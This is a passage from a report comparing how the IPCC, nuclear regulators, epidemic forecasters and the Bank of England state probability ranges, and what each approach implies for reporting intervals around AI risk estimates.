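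The IPCC's likely range narrowed from 3°C wide in the 2013 report to 1.5°C wide in the 2021 report. The first three reports had given the same 1.5 to 4.5°C as the 2013 report, so this was a large change for a range that had barely moved since 1990. But the 2021 very likely range is also 3°C wide, and a reader who compared it with the 2013 likely range without checking the levels might conclude that eight years of research had moved the range up by half a degree without narrowing it.

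### How a 90% model range became a likely range

The best argument for the 66% level comes from how the Fifth Assessment Report handled its temperature projections. The report started with about 40 climate models, which research groups around the world had run with the same assumptions about future emissions. In the highest-emissions scenario, the models' average warming by the end of the century was 3.7°C above the 1986–2005 level, with a standard deviation of 0.7°C.

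The authors then treated the models' results as normally distributed. On a normal curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.64 standard deviations of the mean, which gave them a range of 2.6 to 4.8°C. At this point the 90% described only disagreement among models. It was the same kind of range as the middle 90% of the language models' answers in Kauk's study, though climate models at least calculate their answers from physics.

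Climate models can agree and still be wrong. Research groups borrow code and ideas from one another, so their models share some mistakes, and a process that every model leaves out adds nothing to the spread of results. The IPCC therefore judged that the real climate had a more than 10% chance of falling outside the range. It kept the ends at 2.6 and 4.8°C instead of widening them, and called the range "likely", citing additional uncertainties and different levels of confidence in the models.

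If the probability outside the range is split evenly, relabeling the range raises the chance of warming above 4.8°C from 5% to as much as 17%, although its endpoints stay the same. A reader who took the numbers from the models' output and missed the change of label could understate that chance by a factor of about three.

The IPCC took a similar step for past warming. The Fifth report stated that greenhouse gases likely contributed 0.5 to 1.3°C of warming between 1951 and 2010. According to Dethier, it took the 5–95% confidence intervals from two studies, found the smallest range that covered both, and labelled it "likely". The Sixth report did the same with three studies of total human-caused warming. For 2010–2019, the lowest of the lower ends was 0.89°C and the highest of the upper ends was 1.30°C, which the report rounded outwards to a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. It allowed for extra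 uncertainty twice, by taking a range that covered all three intervals and by giving that range a lower level than any of them.

### Why doubt about a model favours 66%

A simple calculation shows why this step can be reasonable. Suppose the authors have a model that produces a 90% range, and they think there is a 75% chance that the model is sound. If it is unsound, they have no idea whether the range contains the true value. The probability that the range is right is then at least 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%, and could be as high as 92.5% if the range held even when the model was unsound. The authors can therefore call the range likely without saying how the model might fail.

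The authors couldn't call the range very likely (at least 90%) on the same evidence. Even if they widened it to cover everything the model could produce, they could support only 75%, the probability they give to the model being sound. To reach 90%, they would have to estimate what happens if the model is wrong, which they know least about. They can support a 66% statement using the model's 90% range alone, as long as they think the model is at least 73% likely to be sound (0.66 divided by 0.9).

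This is also why defining a range as "at least 66%" can be more honest than defining it as "exactly 66%". The authors in this example know a lower limit on the probability but have no good basis for a single value. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate uncertainty about the structure of a problem, such as missing processes or competing theories. A 95% range leaves little room for that mistake, because whoever publishes it is claiming that all sources of error together, including those nobody has thought of, have only a 5% chance of putting the true value outside the range.

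AI risk models seem at least as exposed to this problem as climate models. Climate models rest on well-tested physics, and researchers can check them against more than a century of temperature records. A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks relies on expert guesses about attackers who may change their methods when defenders respond. If an assessor gave such a model only a 50% chance of being sound, the model alone would support only 45% confidence in its 90% interval (0.5 × 0.9), which is too low for even a likely range.

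However, the relabelling is a coarse correction, since the label drops from 90% to 66% whether the authors' doubts are moderate or severe. It also doesn't show in which direction the model is likely to be wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models leave out some routes to harm, which implies that the true total will more often lie above the range than below it. The probability of a total above a likely range would then be higher than the 17% a reader might expect, and could approach the full 34%.

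Dethier raises a more basic doubt about what the percentage means. He argues that an IPCC likelihood is best read as a score for how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, according to the best available method. This reading lets the IPCC combine studies that use different kinds of statistics, but it makes the practical meaning harder to work out, because someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs a probability they would be willing to act on. In this report's terms, a relabelled range is a credible interval only if its authors would themselves give at least a 66% chance that it contains the true value.

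### Temperature and sea level in one report

By its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC thought it could support a 90% range for global temperature but only a 66% range for sea level. For temperature, it combined the models' projections with observed warming and its new assessment of climate sensitivity, instead of relying on the models' raw spread as it had before. The added evidence provided independent checks on models that projected too much or too little warming.

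The IPCC summary gives these projections for two of the report's emissions scenarios.

| Emissions | Warming in 2081–2100, very likely range | Sea-level rise by 2100, likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 to 2.4°C | 0.32 to 0.62 m |
| Very high | 3.3 to 5.7°C | 0.63 to 1.01 m |

The temperatures are relative to 1850–1900 and the sea levels to 1995–2014. In the very high scenario, the upper end of the range is about 1.7 times the lower end for temperature and 1.6 times for sea level. The sea-level range looks narrower partly because it leaves out up to a third of the probability, while the temperature range leaves out at most a tenth. A reader who assumed that both columns used the same probability level might think scientists were slightly surer about sea level.

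The IPCC explained that it assessed only likely ranges for sea level because it could not properly estimate the distribution of deeply uncertain ice-sheet processes. Parts of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could collapse through processes that scientists have seldom observed and that models represent poorly. Uncertainty is usually called deep when experts don't know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities themselves.

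Publishing 90% ranges for both quantities would have made the table easier to read, but it would have required estimating a 95th percentile for ice-sheet collapse. Anyone who wants a single credible level for all AI risk figures will face the same choice, since a developer may have hundreds of test results on one kind of misuse and almost none on another.

### What a likely range leaves out

Critics answer that decision-makers often most need to know about the uncertain tail. Risk depends on severity as well as probability, and a likely range covers only the more probable outcomes. Suppose an outcome inside the range causes 1 unit of harm, one below it causes none, and one above it causes 10. If 66% of the probability lies inside the range and 17% above it, the upper tail accounts for more than 70% of the expected harm (1.7 units out of 2.36).

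*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) made an early version of this criticism. It argued that the search for consensus drew attention to expected outcomes and left policymakers with too little information about extreme ones. Its case drew on the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published that year, which projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 m by the 2090s. That range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not model them well. The report stated this caveat, but it was easier to miss than the numbers. *Uncertainty* points out that levees built for the middle of the projections are very different from those built for the high end.

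*High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements* (Socolow, 2011) asked the IPCC to say more about dangerous possibilities that scientists did not understand well, and about disagreements among its own authors. *Climate Science Needs to Take Risk Assessment Much More Seriously* (Sutton, 2019) argued that the physical science reports concentrated too much on what was likely. A high climate sensitivity may be improbable, but it can still contribute a large part of the total risk because damage rises steeply with warming.

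Later work on sea level gave the critics numbers for the missing tail. Bamber and colleagues (2019) asked ice-sheet experts for probability distributions and combined them with estimates for the other causes of sea-level rise. For a future with 5°C of warming, their 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100 was above 2 m. The Fifth report's likely range for its highest-emissions scenario had ended at 0.98 m. Part of this gap comes from comparing a 95th percentile with the top of a likely range, so it overstates how far the experts disagreed with the IPCC. But someone building a sea wall needs to know that a 2 m rise is possible, and the likely range did not show that.

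This criticism is persuasive against publishing a likely range alone, but it doesn't show that scientists can estimate the 95th percentile well. Bamber and colleagues estimated it by asking experts to judge processes that the models could not resolve, so their result depends on the quality of those judgements. The case for 66% still holds as a claim about what models can support, but it gives decision-makers no reason to ignore the remaining third of the probability.

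### Storylines for the tail

The IPCC has responded by describing the tail separately. Its 2010 guidance encouraged authors to report on tails, with numbers where possible and in words otherwise. In the Sixth report, the IPCC followed its likely sea-level ranges with a warning that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions. It gave this statement low confidence and drew the higher rise as a separate dashed curve outside the likely range.

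The report also used *storylines*, which describe how an extreme outcome could unfold and what would follow, without giving it a probability. A storyline might start with the collapse of a major Atlantic current and trace the effects on European temperatures, African monsoons and coastal cities. Planners can use it to check whether their defences would cope, but not whether the chance of collapse is below some limit. Similarly, a storyline would help an AI regulator test a developer's emergency plans but wouldn't show whether a model met a limit of 1% per year.

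The IPCC called such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, a name scientists have since criticized. The Sixth report's glossary applied it to outcomes whose probability is low *or not well known*, which are very different things. Participants at a workshop in Paris in November 2025 agreed that "low likelihood" wrongly suggests that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it to be low (proceedings in IPCC, *Progress Reports*, 2026). They proposed the term "High Impact Potential" for events with severe consequences and a probability that scientists don't know well. The IPCC has not adopted these recommendations as policy.

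The same confusion could easily arise with AI. A developer might put loss of control over a model outside its likely range because it had no good way to estimate the chance. Readers would probably conclude that the developer thought the event unlikely.

### Guidance for the Seventh Assessment Report

The IPCC is so far still using its 2010 scales as it prepares its Seventh Assessment Report, which will have a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. In *Background material*, a paper written to prepare participants for an IPCC workshop in February 2026, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) cite the 2010 note as the uncertainty guidance. They suggest that it could be supplemented with methods such as GRADE, a framework for grading the certainty of evidence in systematic reviews. The IPCC has not endorsed the paper.

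*Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) noted that the IPCC had kept its 2010 framework unchanged despite criticism that Fifth report authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. The scales' long use therefore doesn't show that authors find them easy to use. The study examined three later special reports and found that their authors were continuing earlier trends, including a growing use of confidence terms.

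New guidance could still be issued before publication, but the authors are well into the work. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of the physical science volume for August 10 to October 2. Later in October, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timeline for publishing the reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

### The proposal to use IPCC terms for AI risk

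Egg Syntax (2024) argued in *AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that AI safety researchers should standardise their terms for probability ranges, especially in writing for the public. Egg Syntax suggested the IPCC's terms as a reasonable default because climate scientists had used them for decades in a publicly controversial field, and recommended putting the number in brackets after the term, as in "likely (75%)", so that readers wouldn't need to look the term up in a table.

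*AIS terminology proposal* is about which words to use for a probability. It doesn't recommend 66%, or any other level, for the interval around a risk estimate. In the discussion below the proposal, the author agreed that giving the numbers is usually best and said the standard terms were for cases where a writer finds words more natural.

Egg Syntax acknowledged that AI researchers sometimes deal with probabilities more extreme than the IPCC scale can separate. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard gives a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months and a 0.47% chance by 2030. Both would be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale, although the second is 47 times the first. The dashboard's 12.3% chance by 2100 would be "unlikely", a term that also covers 30%. Few people would call a 30% chance of losing a tenth of the world's population "unlikely". Experiments also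 suggest that readers don't interpret such words as the IPCC defines them.

Adding the number in brackets would solve most of this for single probabilities. For ranges, a writer using the terms would at least have to state a probability level. A developer could write that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is "likely (at least 66%)" between 0.1% and 1%, and a regulator would know that up to a third of the probability might lie above the 1% limit.

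## The case for the 5th and 95th percentiles

When nuclear engineers report how often a reactor might have a severe accident, they usually give the 5th and 95th percentiles, the ends of a central 90% interval. A regulator reading the upper end knows that the assessors gave only a 5% probability to anything higher, whereas a "likely" range allows up to 34%.

The quantity is usually the *core damage frequency*, the average number of accidents per year of reactor operation that seriously damage the fuel in the core. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines the percentiles in terms of the true frequency. Producing ranges that satisfy this definition has been a problem since the 1970s.

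### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear plants was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, often called the Rasmussen report after Norman Rasmussen, the engineer who led it. Its team wanted to know how often a reactor core would melt, which had never happened in a commercial reactor. Even three years later, the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years in total (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). By the same arithmetic as for 300 safeguard tests without a failure, 300 reactor-years without a core melt gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 1% per reactor-year, which is far too loose to show whether reactors are safe.

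The Reactor Safety Study team calculated the frequency of a core melt from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to leave records, such as pumps, valves and switches. NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains why the team used ranges for these rates. An ordinary reliability calculation needs one accurate value for each component, taken from data that match its manufacturer, failure mode and environment. The team needed results accurate only to about a factor of ten, so it could give each failure rate a range and a probability distribution, and use data too scattered to support a single value. The distributions were lognormal, with the ends of each range at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The team thus adopted the 90% level to handle patchy inputs, and it gave the study's final results error bars at the same level.

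The study was controversial, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, led by H. W. Lewis, to review it. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. They couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. Many components had too little data, and the study had no good way to quantify *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several components at once. The group also found that the team had misused some statistical methods. Other flaws pushed the estimates upwards. For example, the study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

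EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, responded to the review with its own estimate that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. But it also found that the error bars, which ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, were too small by a factor of 13. People who disagreed about the size of the risk thus agreed that the range was too narrow. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

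The anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes the NRC as responding that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The first prominent 90% ranges in nuclear safety therefore almost certainly contained less than 90% of the probability.

### Four numbers instead of two

The NRC's next major attempt was *Severe Accident Risks*, better known by its report number, NUREG-1150, which covers five US plants. The NRC published a first draft in 1987, changed the analysis substantially after criticism, and issued the final version in December 1990. Where the team could not settle a question with data, it elicited probability distributions from experts. The experts judged, for instance, how fast coolant would leak from damaged pump seals and how much pressure the containment building at the Surry plant in Virginia could withstand.

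NUREG-1150 reported the 5th percentile, median, mean and 95th percentile together. For Surry, it calculated 200 curves, each based on one set of assumptions and showing how often accidents would cause more than any given number of deaths. It then summarised the curves with the same four statistics.

An illustrative lognormal distribution from Siu and colleagues shows how the four numbers relate. Its frequencies are easier to read as accidents per million reactor-years.

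| Statistic | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years | Probability that the true frequency is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 | 5% |
| Median | 10 | 50% |
| Mean | 27 | 76% |
| 95th percentile | 100 | 95% |

Nuclear engineers often summarise such a distribution by its median and its **error factor**, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. Here the 95th percentile is 100 and the median is 10, so the error factor is 10. If the distribution is lognormal, a reader can work out every other percentile from the median and the error factor.

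Printing all four numbers also lets readers check the distribution's shape. A lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10 has a mean 2.7 times its median. If an assessor reported the same percentiles with a mean of 60, readers would know that the upper tail was heavier than lognormal, which they could not tell from the 5th and 95th percentiles alone.

### From component failures to a range

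A PRA uses two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside electrical power, and branches forwards according to which safety systems work. A *fault tree* starts with a system failure and works backwards to the component failures that could cause it. Engineers use both to find the smallest combinations of events that would damage the core, which they call minimal cut sets.

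Suppose a simple plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average, and its core suffers damage if both backup diesel generators then fail to start. If each generator fails on 2% of attempts, the frequency of core damage is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 20 per million years. A real PRA adds up many such combinations.

To get a range, the engineers replace each fixed input with a probability distribution. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), which revises NRC guidance from 2009, accepts two main sources for these distributions. Engineers can update general industry data with a plant's own records by Bayes' rule, or ask experts. A computer then draws one value from every distribution, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this many times. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the results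 that exceed 5% and 95% of the others.

More runs of the program make the calculated mean more precise. Its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it. But the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles stays about the same, because it comes from the engineers' limited knowledge of how the components fail. They could narrow it only by learning more about those failures.

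The ratio between the top and bottom of the range is usually smaller for the whole plant than for individual accidents. Siu and colleagues note that the frequency of a single scenario can be uncertain by several factors of ten, while the total frequency is much less uncertain. The errors partly cancel, as they do when an assessor multiplies independent factors.

### One uncertain rate for many components

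Errors cancel only if they are independent, and many errors in a PRA aren't. The two diesel generators in the example may be the same model, and the engineers may have only one set of data for it. If that model fails more often than they think, they have underestimated the failure rate of both generators. Drouin and colleagues call this the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. To allow for it, the computer must draw one failure rate in each run and use it for both generators.

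Drouin and colleagues show how much this can matter with two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.15%. If the computer draws a separate failure probability for each valve, the mean probability that both fail is 2.3 in a million. If it uses one shared draw for both, the mean is 6.0 in a million, about 2.7 times as high, and the variance is about 50 times as high.

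The mean rises because the average of a squared number is larger than the square of its average. If each valve is ten times more likely to fail than expected, the chance that both fail is a hundred times higher, and these bad cases dominate the average. For a lognormal distribution, the error from ignoring the correlation grows quickly with the number of components. The valve figures correspond to an error factor of about 5. If three such valves all had to fail, ignoring the correlation would understate the mean by a factor of about 19.

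This correlation comes from the engineers' uncertainty about the failure rate the two generators share, so it would remain even if the generators failed independently. A common-cause failure comes from an event in the world, such as a flood that disables both generators. A PRA has to allow for both.

The valve example is also relevant to the AI risk models that Jackson and colleagues found treat their inputs as independent. When an attack needs every step to succeed, that assumption can make the headline estimate too low as well as the interval too narrow.

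### What the range leaves out

Drouin and colleagues divide lack of knowledge about a plant into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. In most PRAs, the published range reflects only parameter uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Usual treatment | In the 5th–95th percentile range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | How often a type of valve fails to open | A probability distribution, carried through by sampling | Yes |
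| Model | How pump seals behave after they lose cooling | Choose one model, then test how much others would change the result | Usually not |
| Completeness | Effects of ageing, or accidents nobody has thought of | Bounding calculations for known gaps, safety margins for unknown ones | No |

Engineers can include model uncertainty in the range by assigning probabilities to several models. NUREG-1150 did this for some questions, but Drouin and colleagues describe it as unusual. Analysts more often choose one model and rerun the calculation with alternatives. In a PRA done that way, "90%" means that the range has a 90% probability of containing the true frequency if the chosen models are right and nothing important is missing. Siu and colleagues define the 95th percentile without that condition, so a reader who applied their definition to a range that reflects only parameter uncertainty would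 be too confident.

NRC and EPRI's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) suggests that, for some reactor accidents, a range built from parameter uncertainties alone would leave out most of what worries experts. Experts on fires, earthquakes, reactor shutdowns and releases of radioactivity listed 133 issues that made their risk assessments uncertain. The report describes 78 of them in detail, and participants ranked nearly all of those as having at least medium significance. The report classes 54 of the 78 as model uncertainties and only four as parameter uncertainties. Most of the others concern the level of detail in the assessment. A count of issues doesn't measure how far each one could move the result, and the workshop left out equipment failures during normal operation, where data are better.

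The IPCC relabelled its 90% model range as "likely", while nuclear engineers usually keep the 90% label and report tests of alternative models separately. A regulator learns more from the engineers' method, because it can show which assumption would raise the estimate and by how much. But somebody copying the range into a summary can easily leave this information out.

### Why the NRC compares the mean with its limits

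The NRC does not normally test whether the 95th percentile is below a limit. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes a plant's owner proposes to the terms of its licence, gives acceptance guidelines for the plant's core damage frequency and for how much the change would increase it. It gives similar guidelines for large early releases of radioactivity. Siu and colleagues quote the 2011 revision, which calls for mean values in the initial comparison because of the way the NRC developed the guidelines. Drouin and colleagues apply the same rule in 2017, citing a 1997 NRC staff paper which pointed out that the commission's safety goals are also meant for comparison with means.

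Whether a limit applies to the mean or the 95th percentile can decide whether a plant passes. If the limit were 50 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, the plant in the example from Siu and colleagues would pass on its mean of 27 but fail on its 95th percentile of 100. The 95th percentile is 3.7 times the mean, whereas widening the interval from 90% to 95% would raise its upper end by a factor of only about 1.6.

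Siu and colleagues concede that the mean has no everyday intuitive meaning, but they think it suits decisions. It is a single number that a regulator can easily compare with a limit, and it depends on the whole distribution, so a longer upper tail raises it even if the median stays the same. When accidents are this rare, it is also very nearly the probability of an accident in the coming year, by Kaplan and Garrick's averaging rule. The 1997 paper found that the mean typically falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles of a PRA's distribution, which corresponds to an error factor between about 6 and 16 if the distribution is lognormal. A test on the mean is therefore stricter than a test on the median, but much less strict than one on the 95th percentile.

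The range is secondary to the mean. Drouin and colleagues say the interval or distribution is also sometimes of interest, and a plant's owner can use it to argue that a change is acceptable. The NRC also considers engineering analyses, safety margins and monitoring plans, so it doesn't decide on the mean alone.

The NRC has regulated reactors for decades without using the 95th percentile for its main test. This weakens one common argument for 90% ranges, that a regulator needs the 95th percentile for such a test. However, an assessor has to work out a distribution before calculating its mean, so someone who can defend a mean should normally be able to publish the 5th and 95th percentiles too.

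### The argument for 90%

Even if the mean decides whether a plant passes, a regulator may want an upper figure for how bad the risk could plausibly be when it plans for emergencies or decides whether a developer should collect more evidence before release. The 95th percentile is a reasonable limit for these purposes because it leaves a 5% probability of something worse. The top of a central 66% interval leaves 17%, about the chance of rolling a six with one die, and few people would call a limit cautious if they expected to exceed it that often.

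A 90% interval is also wide enough to contain the mean of almost any distribution that a PRA is likely to produce, whereas a central 50% interval often isn't. In the example from Siu and colleagues, the upper end of the 50% interval would be 26 accidents per million reactor-years, just below the mean of 27, much as in Murray and colleagues' ransomware results. For lognormal distributions, the mean falls outside the central 50% interval once the error factor exceeds about 9, and outside the central 66% interval above about 23. It stays inside the 90% interval up to an error factor of about 224. A publisher who uses the 90% interval can therefore give the mean, which is the number the NRC would test, and the range around it in one sentence without confusing readers.

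Another advantage is that the IPCC's "very likely" range is also a 90% interval, so officials who read climate assessments could apply a term they already know to AI. However, the IPCC tries to allow for doubts about its models before it calls a range very likely, while a typical nuclear range covers only uncertainty in parameters. An AI developer that followed the nuclear procedure but used the IPCC's term would be claiming more than it had calculated.

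A 90% interval is better than a 66% interval because it shows more of the upper tail. A 95% or 99% interval would show even more, but it would rely on percentiles further out, which assessors know less about. Drouin and colleagues describe experts giving a central value for a failure rate together with its 5th and 95th percentiles. Everything beyond those percentiles comes from the distribution the analyst chooses to fit.

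The shape of the distribution makes a large difference. Siu and colleagues' lognormal distribution, with a 95th percentile of 100 accidents per million reactor-years, has a 99.5th percentile of about 370. A gamma distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles has a 99.5th percentile of only about 180. The gamma is a realistic alternative, since the NRC used gamma distributions for failure rates in data from after the Reactor Safety Study. Two analysts given the same 5th and 95th percentiles by experts could therefore publish 99% intervals whose upper ends differ by a factor of about two.

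The calculation also produces fewer results in the far tail. Of the 200 curves in NUREG-1150's analysis of Surry, ten lie above the 95th percentile at any given number of deaths, five above the 97.5th, and one above the 99.5th. Analysts can get more results there by running the program more often, but that won't show whether they chose the right distribution shape.

These arguments make a 90% interval a sensible compromise when the assessor can defend the quantity's distribution. They don't show that 90% marks a natural boundary between what assessors know and don't know. The Reactor Safety Study's error bars stopped at the 95th percentile and were still much too narrow.

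### Missing accidents and the nuclear reply

A range with percentiles at both ends looks complete even when the analysis behind it leaves out possible accidents. After an earthquake and tsunami led to the accidents at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in March 2011, critics of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) mainly complained that PRAs gave much lower frequencies for major accidents than a simple count of past accidents did, and that they had not predicted the sequence of events at Fukushima. If a PRA leaves out the accident that eventually happens, a reader who relies on its 95th percentile gets a false sense of how bad the risk could be.

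Siu and colleagues wrote their guide to answer these complaints. They reply to the first that dividing past accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Reactors differ in design and location, and their owners have made many safety improvements, often because of earlier accidents or PRAs. We can therefore learn little about a particular plant today from a worldwide average. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the PRA figures are correct.

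Their answer to the second complaint is that a PRA describes what engineers know about possible accidents and does not predict which one will happen. Analysts may leave out a scenario because it seems unimportant to the decision or because nobody knew enough to include it. Siu and colleagues say that decision-makers readily acknowledge this incompleteness, and that the thousands of sequences in a PRA reduce it but do not remove it. Lewis and colleagues similarly said in 1978 that no analyst can prove a set of event trees and fault trees is complete, so what matters is reasonable assurance that the missing accidents would add little to the risk. Frank von Hippel, a member of that group, doubted that the method could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

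PRAs can also be useful when their ranges are wrong. The Reactor Safety Study traced the largest contribution to core melts in one common type of reactor to a problem with check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. By the time Lewis and colleagues reported, the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors. That improvement depended on finding the weak point, and error bars ten times wider would not have changed the decision.

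The nuclear reply is a good defence of PRA but a weaker one of printing "5th to 95th percentile" beside a number without explanation. NRC staff know what a PRA omits, and they can rely on safety margins and inspections to cover some of it. Readers of an AI developer's report may know much less, and Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies often leave out safety margins. The percentiles are the most precise-looking part of the nuclear system, and a developer could copy them without adopting the rest.

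Reactor engineers also have plans of the plant and failure records for many of its parts. An assessor of AI misuse has to guess what attackers will try, and the attackers can choose a route the assessor missed. Where the data were too thin, Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts still use event trees and fault trees to find out how accidents could unfold. They said analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and should not be pressured to give more than rough bounds on what they could not quantify.

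## The case for several numbers, or for no probability interval

Readers of an IPCC or nuclear range see only the percentiles the publisher chose. Epidemic forecasters largely avoid this problem by submitting 23 percentiles with every forecast, so readers can form almost any interval. Some writers think one probability is enough for a decision, and others doubt that probability is a good way to describe the risk of an AI catastrophe.

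### Percentile sets in epidemic forecasting

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions from many research groups. It asked for a median and eleven central intervals, at levels of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then 95% and 98% (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). Together these give 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th.

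Earlier forecasting contests for flu and dengue asked for the probability that the result would fall in each of several preset bands. Organisers can set sensible bands only if they know roughly what numbers to expect, and COVID-19 counts varied too much between places and over time for that. Percentiles work at any scale, so they would also suit AI risks, where one yearly chance might be near 0.001% and another near 10%.

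The original hub closed to new forecasts in May 2024, but the CDC, the US public health agency, uses the same 23 percentiles in its flu contest, FluSight. Each row of a submitted file gives the value of one percentile, along with the date, quantity, place and number of weeks ahead. In one row of a forecast from April 2024, the 30th percentile of Alaska's weekly flu admissions is 8. The rows for the 5th and 95th percentiles give a central 90% interval. The set doesn't include the 17th and 83rd percentiles, which the IPCC uses for sea level, but readers can estimate them from the neighbouring percentiles.

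The true count arrives within weeks, so organisers can score the forecasts. The score for one central interval is its width plus a penalty if the true value falls outside, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the size of the miss multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability the forecaster left outside the interval. Suppose a 90% interval runs from 100 to 200 admissions and the true number is 210. The miss of 10 adds 10 × 20 = 200 points to the width of 100, for a score of 300. A 90% interval of 80 to 220 would score 140, its width with no penalty. For a 50% interval, the multiplier would be only 4, because the forecaster expected to miss half the time. The hub's score combines all eleven intervals and the median, and Bracher and colleagues explain that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting anything other than what they believe.

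Nobody will observe the true yearly frequency of an AI catastrophe, so nobody could score 23 percentiles for it in this way. If the assessor assumed a lognormal distribution, the median and the 95th percentile also determine the other 21, so publishing them saves readers some calculation but adds no information.

Even 23 percentiles leave out the far tail. One example is the expert whose median for the yearly probability of catastrophe was 0.5%, with a 90% interval from 0.05% to 5%. If that expert's distribution is lognormal, values above the 99th percentile contribute about 18% of the mean. A report that gives percentiles should therefore also give the mean, as NUREG-1150 did.

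Readers also can't add percentiles. The CDC warns forecasters not to sum daily percentiles to get a weekly one, because the sum doesn't account for how the days vary together. Suppose an assessor's estimates for two independent kinds of damage each follow a normal distribution with a mean of $100 million and a 95th percentile of $150 million. Adding the two percentiles gives $300 million, but the 95th percentile of the total is about $271 million. If a developer published the random draws from its risk model, a regulator could add the damages within each draw and take percentiles of the totals.

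Forecasters who publish a full set of percentiles still have to choose which interval to put in the headline. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups and announced that hospitals would "likely" report 4,100 to 24,000 admissions in the last week of February. The text doesn't give a probability level for that range, although a specialist could work it out from the underlying files.

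### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November shows the distributions of its inflation, economic growth and unemployment forecasts as shaded bands in fan charts instead of listing percentiles. The Bank expects the outcome to fall in the darkest, central band 30 times in 100. Each of the two surrounding pairs of lighter bands adds another 30, so the whole fan is a 90% interval.

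The Bank sets the width of each fan from its own forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, so the fan shows the typical size of its past errors rather than its current concerns. In November 2026 its main concern was energy prices, which it covered with two scenarios. Its central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 was 4.0%, compared with 5.5% if energy prices rose sharply again and 3.6% if demand weakened. The higher scenario is much further from the central projection than the lower one, but the fan doesn't reflect that.

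Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, advised the Bank to drop the charts in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), arguing that they had weak conceptual foundations, got little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly. He preferred a published record of past errors, a discussion of risks and some alternative scenarios. In a partial reply about eighteen months later, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, Bank staff (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) said the Bank would keep the charts "for now" but describe the balance of risks in words.

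Bernanke's complaint about public attention is a good reason not to lead with a whole distribution, but it does little to justify withholding one from specialists. Outside researchers can check a published distribution against outcomes. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found the Bank of England's fan charts relatively well calibrated for inflation and less so for growth. An AI developer could build similar charts for things it can count, such as security incidents, but it has no record of past forecast errors from which to build one for catastrophes.

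### One probability for a one-off event

Some forecasters would say that the probability of a single event doesn't need a range around it, because the uncertainty averages out. Suppose two assessors both put the chance of a catastrophe next year at 1%. One is certain that the yearly frequency is 1%. The other thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages to 1%.

If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, an assessor who is certain that the risk this year is 1% expects a loss of $1 billion. An assessor who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% expects the same loss, because the average of $0.1 billion and $1.9 billion is $1 billion. If they care only about the average loss, both should pay up to $1 billion for a safeguard that removes the risk for the year, and an interval would not help them decide whether to buy it.

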